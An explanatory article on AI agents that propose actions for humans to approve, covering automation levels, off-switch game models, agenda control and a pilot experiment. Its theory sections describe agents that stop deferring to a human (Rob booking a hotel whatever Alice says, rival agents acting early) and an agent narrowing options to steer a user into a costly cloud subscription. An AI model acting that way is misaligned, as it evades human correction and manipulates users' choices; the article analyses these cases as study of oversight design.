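# AI Agents That Propose and Humans Who Choose: Effects on Efficiency, Safety and Satisfaction

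## What it means for an AI agent to propose and a human to choose

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to search files, run commands, send messages or place orders. Many agents stop before the last step and present one or more courses of action to a person, who picks one, changes it or turns it down. The agent is then the *proposer*, which works out the options, and the person is the *decider*, whose choice determines what happens. Other designs swap these roles or give the person only a moment to object. Designs called "human in the loop" vary widely in how much of the decision the person makes.

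Engineers met the problem long before language models, in undersea robots, cockpits and control rooms, and much of the vocabulary is theirs.

### Four steps and an example

Getting from a request to a result takes four steps: gathering information, generating options, choosing, and carrying out the choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process in almost the same way. Its four functions, as *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) lists them, are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Generating options deserves its own step because whoever lists the options limits what the decider can choose.

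Suppose a laptop is nearly full and its owner asks an agent to free some space. The agent scans the disk and returns an *option set*, the list of alternatives the owner sees. Each option comes with a *rationale*, the reasons for it, and a *risk assessment*, which covers what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that is, and whether the owner can undo it.

| Option | Rationale | What could go wrong | Can the owner undo it? |
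|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files (8 GB) | Programs recreate them when needed | Some programs start slowly once; likely, trivial | No need, the files come back |
| Move old video projects to an external drive (60 GB) | Nobody has opened them for two years | The drive fails or goes missing; unlikely, serious | Yes, by copying them back while the drive works |
| Delete old phone backups (90 GB) | Newer backups exist online | The online backups turn out incomplete; unlikely, severe | No |

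The third option frees the most space, but it is the only one that cannot be undone. Whether it is worth choosing depends on how much the owner values the photos, which the agent cannot learn by scanning the disk.

### The main designs

| Design | Gathers information | Generates options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several options | Agent | Agent | Person, within the list | Agent or person |
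| One recommendation | Agent | Agent | Agent picks, person accepts or refuses | Agent or person |
| Plan review | Agent | Agent | Person, once for the whole plan | Agent |
| Permission prompt | Agent | Agent | Person, for each action | Agent |
| Action unless vetoed | Agent | Agent | Agent, unless the person objects in time | Agent |
| Reversed, person proposes | Person, with additions from the agent | Person | Person after the agent's evaluation, or the agent | Agent or person |
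| Reversed, agent leads | Agent, which also asks the person | Agent | Agent | Agent |

When the agent offers several options, the laptop's owner sees all three rows of the storage list and picks one. This design is common in at least one field, visual analytics. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 systems in which a person and a program explore data together, and 20 of them offer a few options.

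With one recommendation, the agent shows only the second row, moving the videos, and the owner accepts or refuses. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) use the phrase "recommend and defend" for systems that give a recommendation and then explain it. They argue that the person starts from a finished conclusion and reasons backwards, so a tool meant to support a decision ends up automating it. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but the storage case illustrates the concern. An owner who sees only the video option will probably ask whether it is acceptable, and may never ask whether clearing temporary files would have been enough.

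A *plan review* and a *permission prompt* both end in a yes or a no, but they differ in how much the person approves at once. In a plan review, the agent sets out the whole job (clear the temporary files, copy the videos, check the copies, delete the originals), and the owner approves, refuses or edits it before anything happens. This interrupts the owner only once and shows that the check comes before the deletion, but circumstances may have changed by the time the agent reaches a step. A permission prompt asks about a single action, such as deleting a folder, just before the agent takes it. The information is current, but the owner sees the action out of context and must answer forty prompts to delete forty folders. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many prompts, and one place to look for it is in approval rates in coding tools.

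Under action unless vetoed, the agent treats silence as consent. *Plan or not* (2014) describes an urban search and rescue robot with a remote human teammate who sees only the robot's video. Each time the robot finishes an action, the interface beeps and gives the person 10 seconds to choose the next one from a list. If the person does nothing, a robot with planning software carries out the next step of its plan, while a version without the planner waits. On the laptop, the agent would announce that it will clear the temporary files in ten minutes. If the owner is at lunch and misses the announcement, deleting temporary files does no harm, but deleting the phone backups could.

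In the *reversed arrangement*, either the person proposes and the AI evaluates or decides, or the AI leads and asks people for input. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (2023) distinguishes three orders. The machine may recommend first; the person may decide first and then see the recommendation; or the person may decide first and then choose whether to see it. In the second and third orders, the person is expected to compare their own view with the machine's rather than anchor on whatever appears first. In the storage case, the owner first proposes deleting the phone backups, and the agent then points out that the online copy is four months old. Holmberg and colleagues describe two milder variants: a system that lays out evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending any, and a "reflection machine" that only asks questions. Experiments with pilots have compared this kind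 of support with plain recommendations.

The AI or machine can also make the final decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) mentions ignition locks that test a driver's breath. The driver proposes to drive, and the lock can keep the car from starting. An agent that blocks a user from deleting the only copy of a file would work the same way. In the other reversed design, the agent runs the whole clean-up and asks the owner only which video projects are finished, so the owner supplies information but decides very little.

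### The ten-level scale

The usual scale for such designs has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Shneiderman reproduces the levels in their 2000 wording.

| Level | The computer's part | Matching design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the person does everything | |
| 2 | Offers every possible option | Several options, unfiltered |
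| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Several options |
| 4 | Suggests one | One recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Plan review, permission prompt |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
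| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* gives an aviation example of level 7. Older aircraft systems only warned the pilot of approaching ground, while newer ones take control if the pilot does not react.

The scale is useful for placing a design but works poorly for much beyond that. On a single screen, the rescue robot lists all applicable actions (level 2), highlights one (level 4) and carries it out after ten seconds (level 6). Plan review and permission prompts share level 5, although they place very different demands on attention. The reversed arrangement has no level because the scale covers only arrangements in which the computer proposes. Sheridan did not regard the scale as precise either. Shneiderman quotes his remark from 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". *Automation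 as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) reprinted the scale for air traffic controllers with nine levels.

Shneiderman goes further and rejects the single scale from human control to automation, because it implies that more of one means less of the other. He thinks this is false, since a modern camera automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in charge. He therefore puts control and automation on separate axes and looks for designs that are high on both. This seems right for agents. An agent may do a lot of automated work to produce a good set of options with honest risk assessments, and those options can give the owner more control than searching through folders unaided.

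Designers have nonetheless based rules on the scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative, which is level 4. Read literally, this advice rules out even an agent that deletes the phone backups after the owner approves, so the owner would have to delete them by hand.

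### Three outcomes and how to measure them

*Efficiency* covers how long a job takes from request to result, how much of it gets done, and how often the person has to stop other work. A fair measure includes the minutes the person spends reading options and the hours the agent waits for an answer. Older research on automation used related measures. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared levels of automation by the three measures in its title, where situation awareness means how well operators understand what is happening around them.

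*Safety* concerns harmful actions. To measure it, researchers have to count both the harmful proposals that people stop or let through and the errors that people add. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposals that would do harm, *s* the share of those that the person stops, and *a* the share of harmless proposals that the person turns into harmful ones, for instance by picking a worse option. Harm then occurs in a share *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*a* of all cases, and the human choice improves safety only if *ps* is larger than (1 − *p*)*a*. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the person stops 60% of those. If the person turns 2% of the harmless proposals into harmful ones, harm falls from 5% to 3.9%. If that share is 4%, harm rises to 5.8%, even though the person still stops most of the harmful proposals. This formula treats all harms as equal, but losing a photo archive is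 worse than a slow program start, so a serious study also weighs severity.

*Satisfaction* is what people report or reveal about the experience: questionnaire ratings, preferences between designs, and the sense of being in control. Satisfaction and safety do not always go together. An owner who answers forty prompts may feel in control and still approve the deletion of the wrong folder.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The FAA chapter describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, the person accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it or despite contrary information, as when the owner approves deleting "duplicate" backups although the dates on screen show that they are the only ones. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it, as when the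 owner doesn't notice that a faulty program is filling the disk because the agent's list doesn't mention it. According to the chapter, early training may reduce commission errors among newcomers but is less likely to help with omissions, or with the errors of experts. This is a problem for agents that propose, because overlooking an option the agent left out is an error of omission.

The hope is for *complementarity*, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. If people working alone make the right choice 80% of the time, the AI alone 90%, and the pair 87%, the AI has helped the people, but the pair falls short of complementarity because the AI does better alone. Many AI researchers expected explanations to produce complementarity by showing people when to rely on the AI. Holmberg and colleagues describe the results as mixed and dependent on context.

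### Why designers leave the choice to people

If the AI alone may do better than the pair, the case for a human decider cannot rest on accuracy alone and depends largely on values the agent does not know. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts business decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, which includes how hard an error is to reverse. One New Zealand, a telecoms company, lets agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that customers ask in its app. For power use in its network, an agent recommends and people decide, because the decision trades reliability against cost and customer experience. Some high-stakes decisions did not require a person because they were well defined and had clear rules. The FAA's advice likewise concerns tasks with more uncertainty as well as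 more risk. The MIT material consists of interviews with executives at nine companies, so it is evidence of how firms divide decisions but not much evidence of whether the division works.

Accountability is another reason. One New Zealand deploys an agent only if a named business owner answers for its results. Sheridan doubted that responsibility is so easy to assign after an accident, when the cause may be unusual weather, software not designed for the situation, or a slight misunderstanding of what the automation was doing. He added that simply switching to manual control is not a safe answer, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong. He wanted system developers to specify in advance who has authority and responsibility.

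In some fields the law will also require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, broadly those in sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as hiring, and those in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A program that tidies a private laptop falls outside it. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

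- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every decision beforehand. The article comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

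As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

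## Theory: when an agent should leave the choice to a human

An agent that does not know what a person values can ask before it acts. Game theory shows when asking is better than acting without asking, and by how much. The simplest models assume that the agent and the person have the same goal. When their goals may differ, the right to choose protects the person less than one might expect.

### The off-switch game

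*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model. An agent is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, but the agent can only estimate it. The agent can act at once (yielding *U*), stop (yielding 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it (*U*) or refuse it (0). The agent aims only to benefit the human. The original question was whether a machine would disable its own off switch, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any case in which an agent may leave a decision to a person. A permission prompt is one such case.

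An agent that doesn't ask has to act or stop on its estimate alone. The better of the two is worth max(E[*U*], 0), where E is the average over everything the agent considers possible. If the agent proposes and the human judges perfectly, the human approves when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative. The result is then max(*U*, 0) in every case, and E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[*U*] and at least 0, so

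E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Proposing is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks both a gain and a loss are possible.

Suppose an agent could delete a folder of old video projects. With probability 0.6 the owner has finished with them and deletion is worth +10. With probability 0.4 the owner still needs them and deletion is worth −10. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner refuses if they still need the projects. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that asking prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

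### Mistaken answers and costly questions

Real owners make mistakes. If an owner rejects good actions and approves bad ones with the same probability *e*, proposing yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. Acting still yields 2, so proposing is worse once *e* exceeds 0.4.

| How the owner answers | Value of proposing (acting yields 2) |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 6 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 5 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 2 |
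| Approves everything | 2 |
| Approves 97% at random, without looking | 1.94 |
| Approves 97% at random, judges the other 3% perfectly | 2.12 |

In the fifth row, asking is slightly worse than not asking, because the owner's few refusals block good and bad deletions alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that an agent never gains by waiting for a human's answer if that answer has nothing to do with *U*. Finding out how often people catch bad proposals requires usage data.

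Wängberg and colleagues derive a formula for the value of proposing that allows any beliefs and separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the video example, the value is 6(1 − *r*) − 4*w*, where *r* is the share of good deletions the owner wrongly refuses and *w* is the share of bad ones the owner wrongly approves. If a wrong deletion costs 100 instead of 10, acting unasked yields −34, so the agent's best alternative to asking is to do nothing. If both error rates equal *e*, proposing yields 6 − 46*e*, which is positive only when *e* is below about 13%. An agent should therefore not propose a very dangerous action to an inattentive owner.

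The original paper assumes a more forgiving pattern of error, in which people slip mainly on cases that hardly matter. The probability of approval is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 2, the human errs in under 1% of cases worth plus or minus 10, but in 38% of those worth plus or minus 1. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

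σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess).

The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the human's approval rises steeply with *U*. The second is what the agent would lose if overruling were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the unfavourable case with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child is a poor judge, so an off switch would do more harm than good. It is plausible that approval rises with *U* for people who can see the stakes, but less so for an owner who doesn't read the prompt.

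When an agent is already confident, even a little miscommunication can make asking a human worse than acting alone. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob judges the booking's value to Alice to be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If she misspeaks or Rob mishears her more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

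Neth also distinguishes an agent that defers, which has to do what the person says, from one that only learns, which hears the answer and then decides for itself. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. This is a serious objection to the off-switch result as a safety guarantee. The model was attractive because designers would not have to write down human values correctly. But once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about those values, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth adds that nothing in current AI systems obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

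An earlier reply by Carey argues that a guarantee of shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, and not on that of an entire prior or reward function, according to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A permission check in separate code that blocks every deletion until the owner approves comes close to this, because it doesn't rely on the agent calculating that it should ask.

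Questions also take time. If each one lowers the payoff by *c*, the agent in the video example should ask only while 4 − 10*e* is larger than *c*. For the hotel, even a perfect answer adds only 0.5, so a small interruption cancels the benefit. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions behind the off-switch result, namely that asking does not lower the payoff, that the human is rational, and that the parties play the game only once. It argues that small changes to any of them can produce an agent that does not defer.

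In longer tasks, the agent also has to decide when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats this as a scheduling problem that aims to minimise the user's total time. Suppose an agent takes twelve steps, gets the third one wrong, and asks for confirmation only at the end. The user notices the error and inspects three states in turn from the start to locate it, and the agent then redoes ten steps. Confirming every step would have caught the error immediately, but the user would have to answer a question at every step even when nothing goes wrong. The best interval depends on how often the agent makes errors and how hard they are to trace.

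### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has a program for deleting files that was written for one of these versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

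| User's system | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent asks only about the newer program and runs the older one without asking, since the older one can at worst fail harmlessly. Always asking is therefore not the best policy here, even though both parties have the same aim and the human is perfectly rational.

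A good rationale would improve the result in this example. If the agent could say which version its program was for, the user would approve exactly the two matching cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. When the pair follows its best joint strategy, giving the human more information or letting the agent say only a little more never worsens the expected result, but it can lead the agent to ask less often.

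*The Oversight Game* (2025) turns the one-off choice into a repeated one. In each round the agent chooses to act or ask while the human chooses to trust or oversee, and a check takes place only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both sides have full information in that model. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the human knows their own preferences and only the agent knows how good its proposals are. The second model is probably closer to how people use agents at work, where the user knows the purpose of a job and the agent has read the files.

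*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, is another extension, and it examines whether agents still defer to a human when several agents interact. They may not, because waiting for a human can give a rival an advantage if the rival might act without approval. Two rival agents may therefore both act early, even though each would have waited on its own.

### From one proposal to a list

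A list lets the person do more than veto a proposal. Suppose each option's value to the person is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the person always recognises the best one. The best of *k* options is then worth 100*k*/(*k* + 1) on average. Suppose also that the effort of reading and comparing subtracts 4 points per option.

| Options shown | Average value of the best | Gain from the last option added | Value after reading costs |
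|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | | 46 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 75 | 8.3 | 63 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 64 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 3.3 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.9 | 50.9 |

The second option adds more value than the last three in a list of ten combined. After the fourth, each new option adds less than the effort of reading it takes away. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but diminishing gains are typical of independent draws. Near copies add even less, because the best of four similar plans is hardly better than any one of them. If the decider picks at random, a list of any length is worth 50 on average, minus the effort of reading it. Researchers can estimate the best length by testing lists of different lengths.

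Lists can also combine two imperfect judgements. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an algorithm that ranks *n* items and shows its top *k* to a person, who then chooses using their own imperfect ranking. The algorithm decides alone when *k* = 1, and the person decides alone when *k* = *n*. In several of the paper's cases, the pair does better with a list of intermediate length than either would alone, which is called complementarity. This can happen even when the two are equally accurate.

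An example with three items shows why. The algorithm and the person each rank the items according to the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, here by half. Each puts the best item first 57% of the time. If the algorithm shows its top two and the person chooses between them independently, the best item is chosen 60% of the time. The person sometimes picks the best item when the algorithm ranked it second, and this happens slightly more often than the person rejects the best item when the algorithm ranked it first.

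The gain depends on that independence. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as correct and only adds their own noise to it, the success rate in the same example falls to 48%, below what either achieves alone. Donahue and colleagues find that the joint system always does worse with this kind of anchoring. An agent that shows its options in random order may therefore help more than one that puts its top-ranked option first, provided the person has some judgement of their own to add.

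### Agenda control

So far, the proposer and the decider have had the same goal. Now suppose the company behind the storage agent also sells cloud subscriptions, and the agent works in the company's interest.

| Option | Value to the owner | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the disk full | 0 | 0 |
| Move the files to a drive the owner already has | 8 | 0 |
| Small cloud subscription | 6 | 4 |
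| Large cloud subscription | 3 | 9 |

An owner who sees all four rows moves the files to the drive. If the agent offers only the large subscription, the owner compares 3 with 0 and accepts. Nobody has lied, and the owner has chosen freely and rationally, but the large subscription is the worst of the three ways to fix the problem.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a single figure, which voters can accept or reject. The worse the fallback (what happens if voters reject the proposal), the larger the budget the official can get. If the disk still had some room and doing nothing were worth 5 to the owner, the owner would refuse the large subscription and the company would have to offer the small one. If doing nothing were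 worth 7, the owner would refuse both.

One of Romer and Rosenthal's examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size would not depend on the old bridge's condition. They also proposed a test with school budgets in Oregon, where the amount a district could spend without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that spent little in 1916 should end up with larger budgets, since their voters face a worse fallback. The 1978 paper does not test this prediction.

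The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the deciders will accept and that they vote once, with no rival proposals. An owner who can refuse and ask for something else, or who remembers the drive in the cupboard, is in a better position. It also helps the owner if the proposer is unsure what they will veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines this case. Such a proposer may do best by offering a menu, because someone who would have refused the large subscription may take the small one. The person with the veto then often gets their first choice. It seems to follow that an agent whose aims differ from its user's has less reason to offer a real choice when it has a detailed profile of that user.

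Conflicting aims also make an agent's rationale less informative. In the strategic case of *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), an algorithm knows everything the human knows and more, but can only recommend. The more the two disagree about the ideal decision, the less precise the information that passes between them. In the extreme case, the algorithm makes the same recommendation whatever the facts, so the person learns nothing from it. One remedy is competition between advocates with opposing aims, which limits how selective each can be, according to older work by Dewatripont and Tirole cited in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). A simple version of this would be a second agent, from another company, whose job is to add missing options.

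### Formal and real authority

Even with a complete list, a person may approve whatever the agent suggests. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. In their model, a principal can overrule a subordinate at any time. But a principal who knows little about the projects risks picking a worse one, and so does best to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal as long as their aims are reasonably close.

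In the model, the principal learns enough to choose alone with probability *d*, and the agent finds a project with probability *g*. The principal's favourite project yields *B*. The agent's favourite yields α*B* on average, where α measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of checking, the principal can expect

*dB* + (1 − *d*)*g*α*B*.

With *B* = 100, α = 0.7 and *g* = 0.9, a principal who is informed 20% of the time gets 70.4, and the agent's choice prevails in 72% of cases. A principal who has the same rights but is informed only 5% of the time gets 64.9, and the agent's choice prevails in 85.5% of cases.

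Several features of agent software lower *d*. In the model, principals check less when the agent is more capable or more trustworthy, which is sensible but leaves them exposed to the remaining errors. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one person may supervise several agents at once. Urgency also makes checks more cursory. Aghion and Tirole also consider approval after the fact, where the agent goes ahead and the principal can reverse the decision at some loss. The principal then steps in only if letting the decision stand would cause a greater loss. Approval after the fact works only for actions that someone can undo.

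Rubber-stamping has an advantage in Aghion and Tirole's model because subordinates put in more effort when they expect to get their way. This applies less easily to software, whose effort doesn't drop when a user rejects a proposal. The effect on communication could matter more, because a strategic agent may have less reason to share information that the human could use to overrule it, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests when it applies the theory to AI.

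People can give up real authority simply to avoid effort. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either accepts the AI's answer or makes the effort to work out their own. They accept unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the ratio of effort to stakes. If that ratio is 0.1, someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts advice that is right 78% of the time. Apparent automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to a job that pays the same whether or not the person thinks. To correct this, the paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

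*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) concludes that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise approval becomes a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes they could not control.

### What the models cannot show about people

Most of the conclusions depend on a person's error rate, which the models take as given. In the video example, asking is worth a lot at *e* = 0.1 and nothing at *e* = 0.4, and no theorem establishes which rate is realistic for a tired office worker. The rate probably also rises with each question because of approval fatigue, and a fixed penalty per question doesn't account for that increase.

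People may also care about things other than the result. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) allows that a mistake may feel worse when the person made it against the machine's advice. Someone who feels this way will follow a recommendation they doubt. Neth mentions that a proposal might also change what the person wants, in which case there is no fixed *U* for the agent to discover. These models mostly leave out satisfaction. They treat an interruption as a drawback, although some users may like being asked.

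It is also hard to tell from behaviour which model applies. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail. A 97% approval rate could come from an excellent agent with an attentive owner, or from an owner who clicks yes without reading. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know which proposals were bad, for instance by planting some themselves.

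## Experiments on who proposes first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether people catch bad proposals by planting one in an experiment with 30 airline pilots. Some pilots had to propose their own routes, while others received one from a computer. The software was primitive by today's standards, but the pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how a bad suggestion affected their reasoning.

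### Thirty pilots and four flights

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each attended a three-hour session and spent about half of it learning to use a planning program. The program showed a map with the current weather, a forecast for one hour ahead, and the fuel and time that each route would need. The pilots then decided what the aircraft should do in four flights that had recently taken off and had storms ahead.

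The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. This is a reversed arrangement, since the person proposes and the computer evaluates.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
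- **Automatic.** The computer also offered a route unasked, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could still sketch routes or request others.

The pilot made the final choice in all three.

| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | The faster way round the storm (north) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
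| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor route (east) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | The shorter way round the storm (north) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The computer was good at searching through many possible routes. On the Joliet flight, the storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds. Four sketching pilots went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer, and three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

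The San Antonio flight was also the one that Layton and colleagues picked because they knew the computer's automatic suggestion would be poor. The weather data were real. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and the computer treated the forecast as certain. When asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, it suggested one to the east that ran between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, so the two could have merged, and the route also passed very close to another intense storm in the forecast. A program that allowed for forecast errors would have kept well away. When a pilot accepted light turbulence and light rain, the computer found the better route to the west.

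Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, and so did three in the on-request group. One pilot in the sketching group came up with it unaided. By the safety formula given earlier, the automatic group stopped 60% of the harmful proposals, but on this flight they would have been safer with no proposal.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight plan. That is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. The researchers used a chi-square test to compare the three groups on the Northbrook and Joliet flights. Applying the same test to the San Antonio flight shows that chance alone would produce differences this large about 30% of the time. With four out of ten pilots accepting the plan,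 the true acceptance rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The evidence for a difference on the Northbrook flight is much stronger, since chance would produce one that large less than 0.4% of the time. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that an early suggestion changes which route pilots choose, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they accept a dangerous one.

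Planting an error also makes the error rate artificial. One in four of these flights came with a poor suggestion, and people may check less carefully when errors are rarer. All the pilots also took the flights in the same order, so the automatic group had seen two good suggestions before the bad one. This order is realistic, because people usually come to trust a tool after it has worked, but we don't know how the pilots would have treated a bad suggestion on their first flight.

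### How an early suggestion changed the search

On the San Antonio flight, the pilots with automatic suggestions chose the poor route most often, even though they looked hardest for alternatives. In the think-aloud records, nine of the ten worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. This contradicts the obvious explanation that the automatic group stopped thinking.

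They made their mistake when they compared the routes. Several noted the eastern suggestion, produced a western route themselves, and saw that moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes on the last third of the western route. They rejected it for that reason alone and chose the eastern one, without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route. A single recommendation may therefore do more than keep people from looking for other options, as Holmberg and colleagues fear. It can also become the default that people return to whenever an alternative shows a flaw.

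Drawing a route made some risks easier to notice. On the Northbrook flight, the sketching pilots had to decide at one navigation point whether to turn south towards their destination or stay north of the storm for longer. They zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw how closely the southern turn passed the storm. Six of them chose a wider route, and some wondered aloud how far the storm might move. Most pilots who received a complete route from the computer looked at it on the national map and concluded that it was fine. Both routes were acceptable that day, but only drawing led pilots to consider whether the forecast might be wrong. Layton and colleagues admit that, as designers, they had also overlooked this uncertainty.

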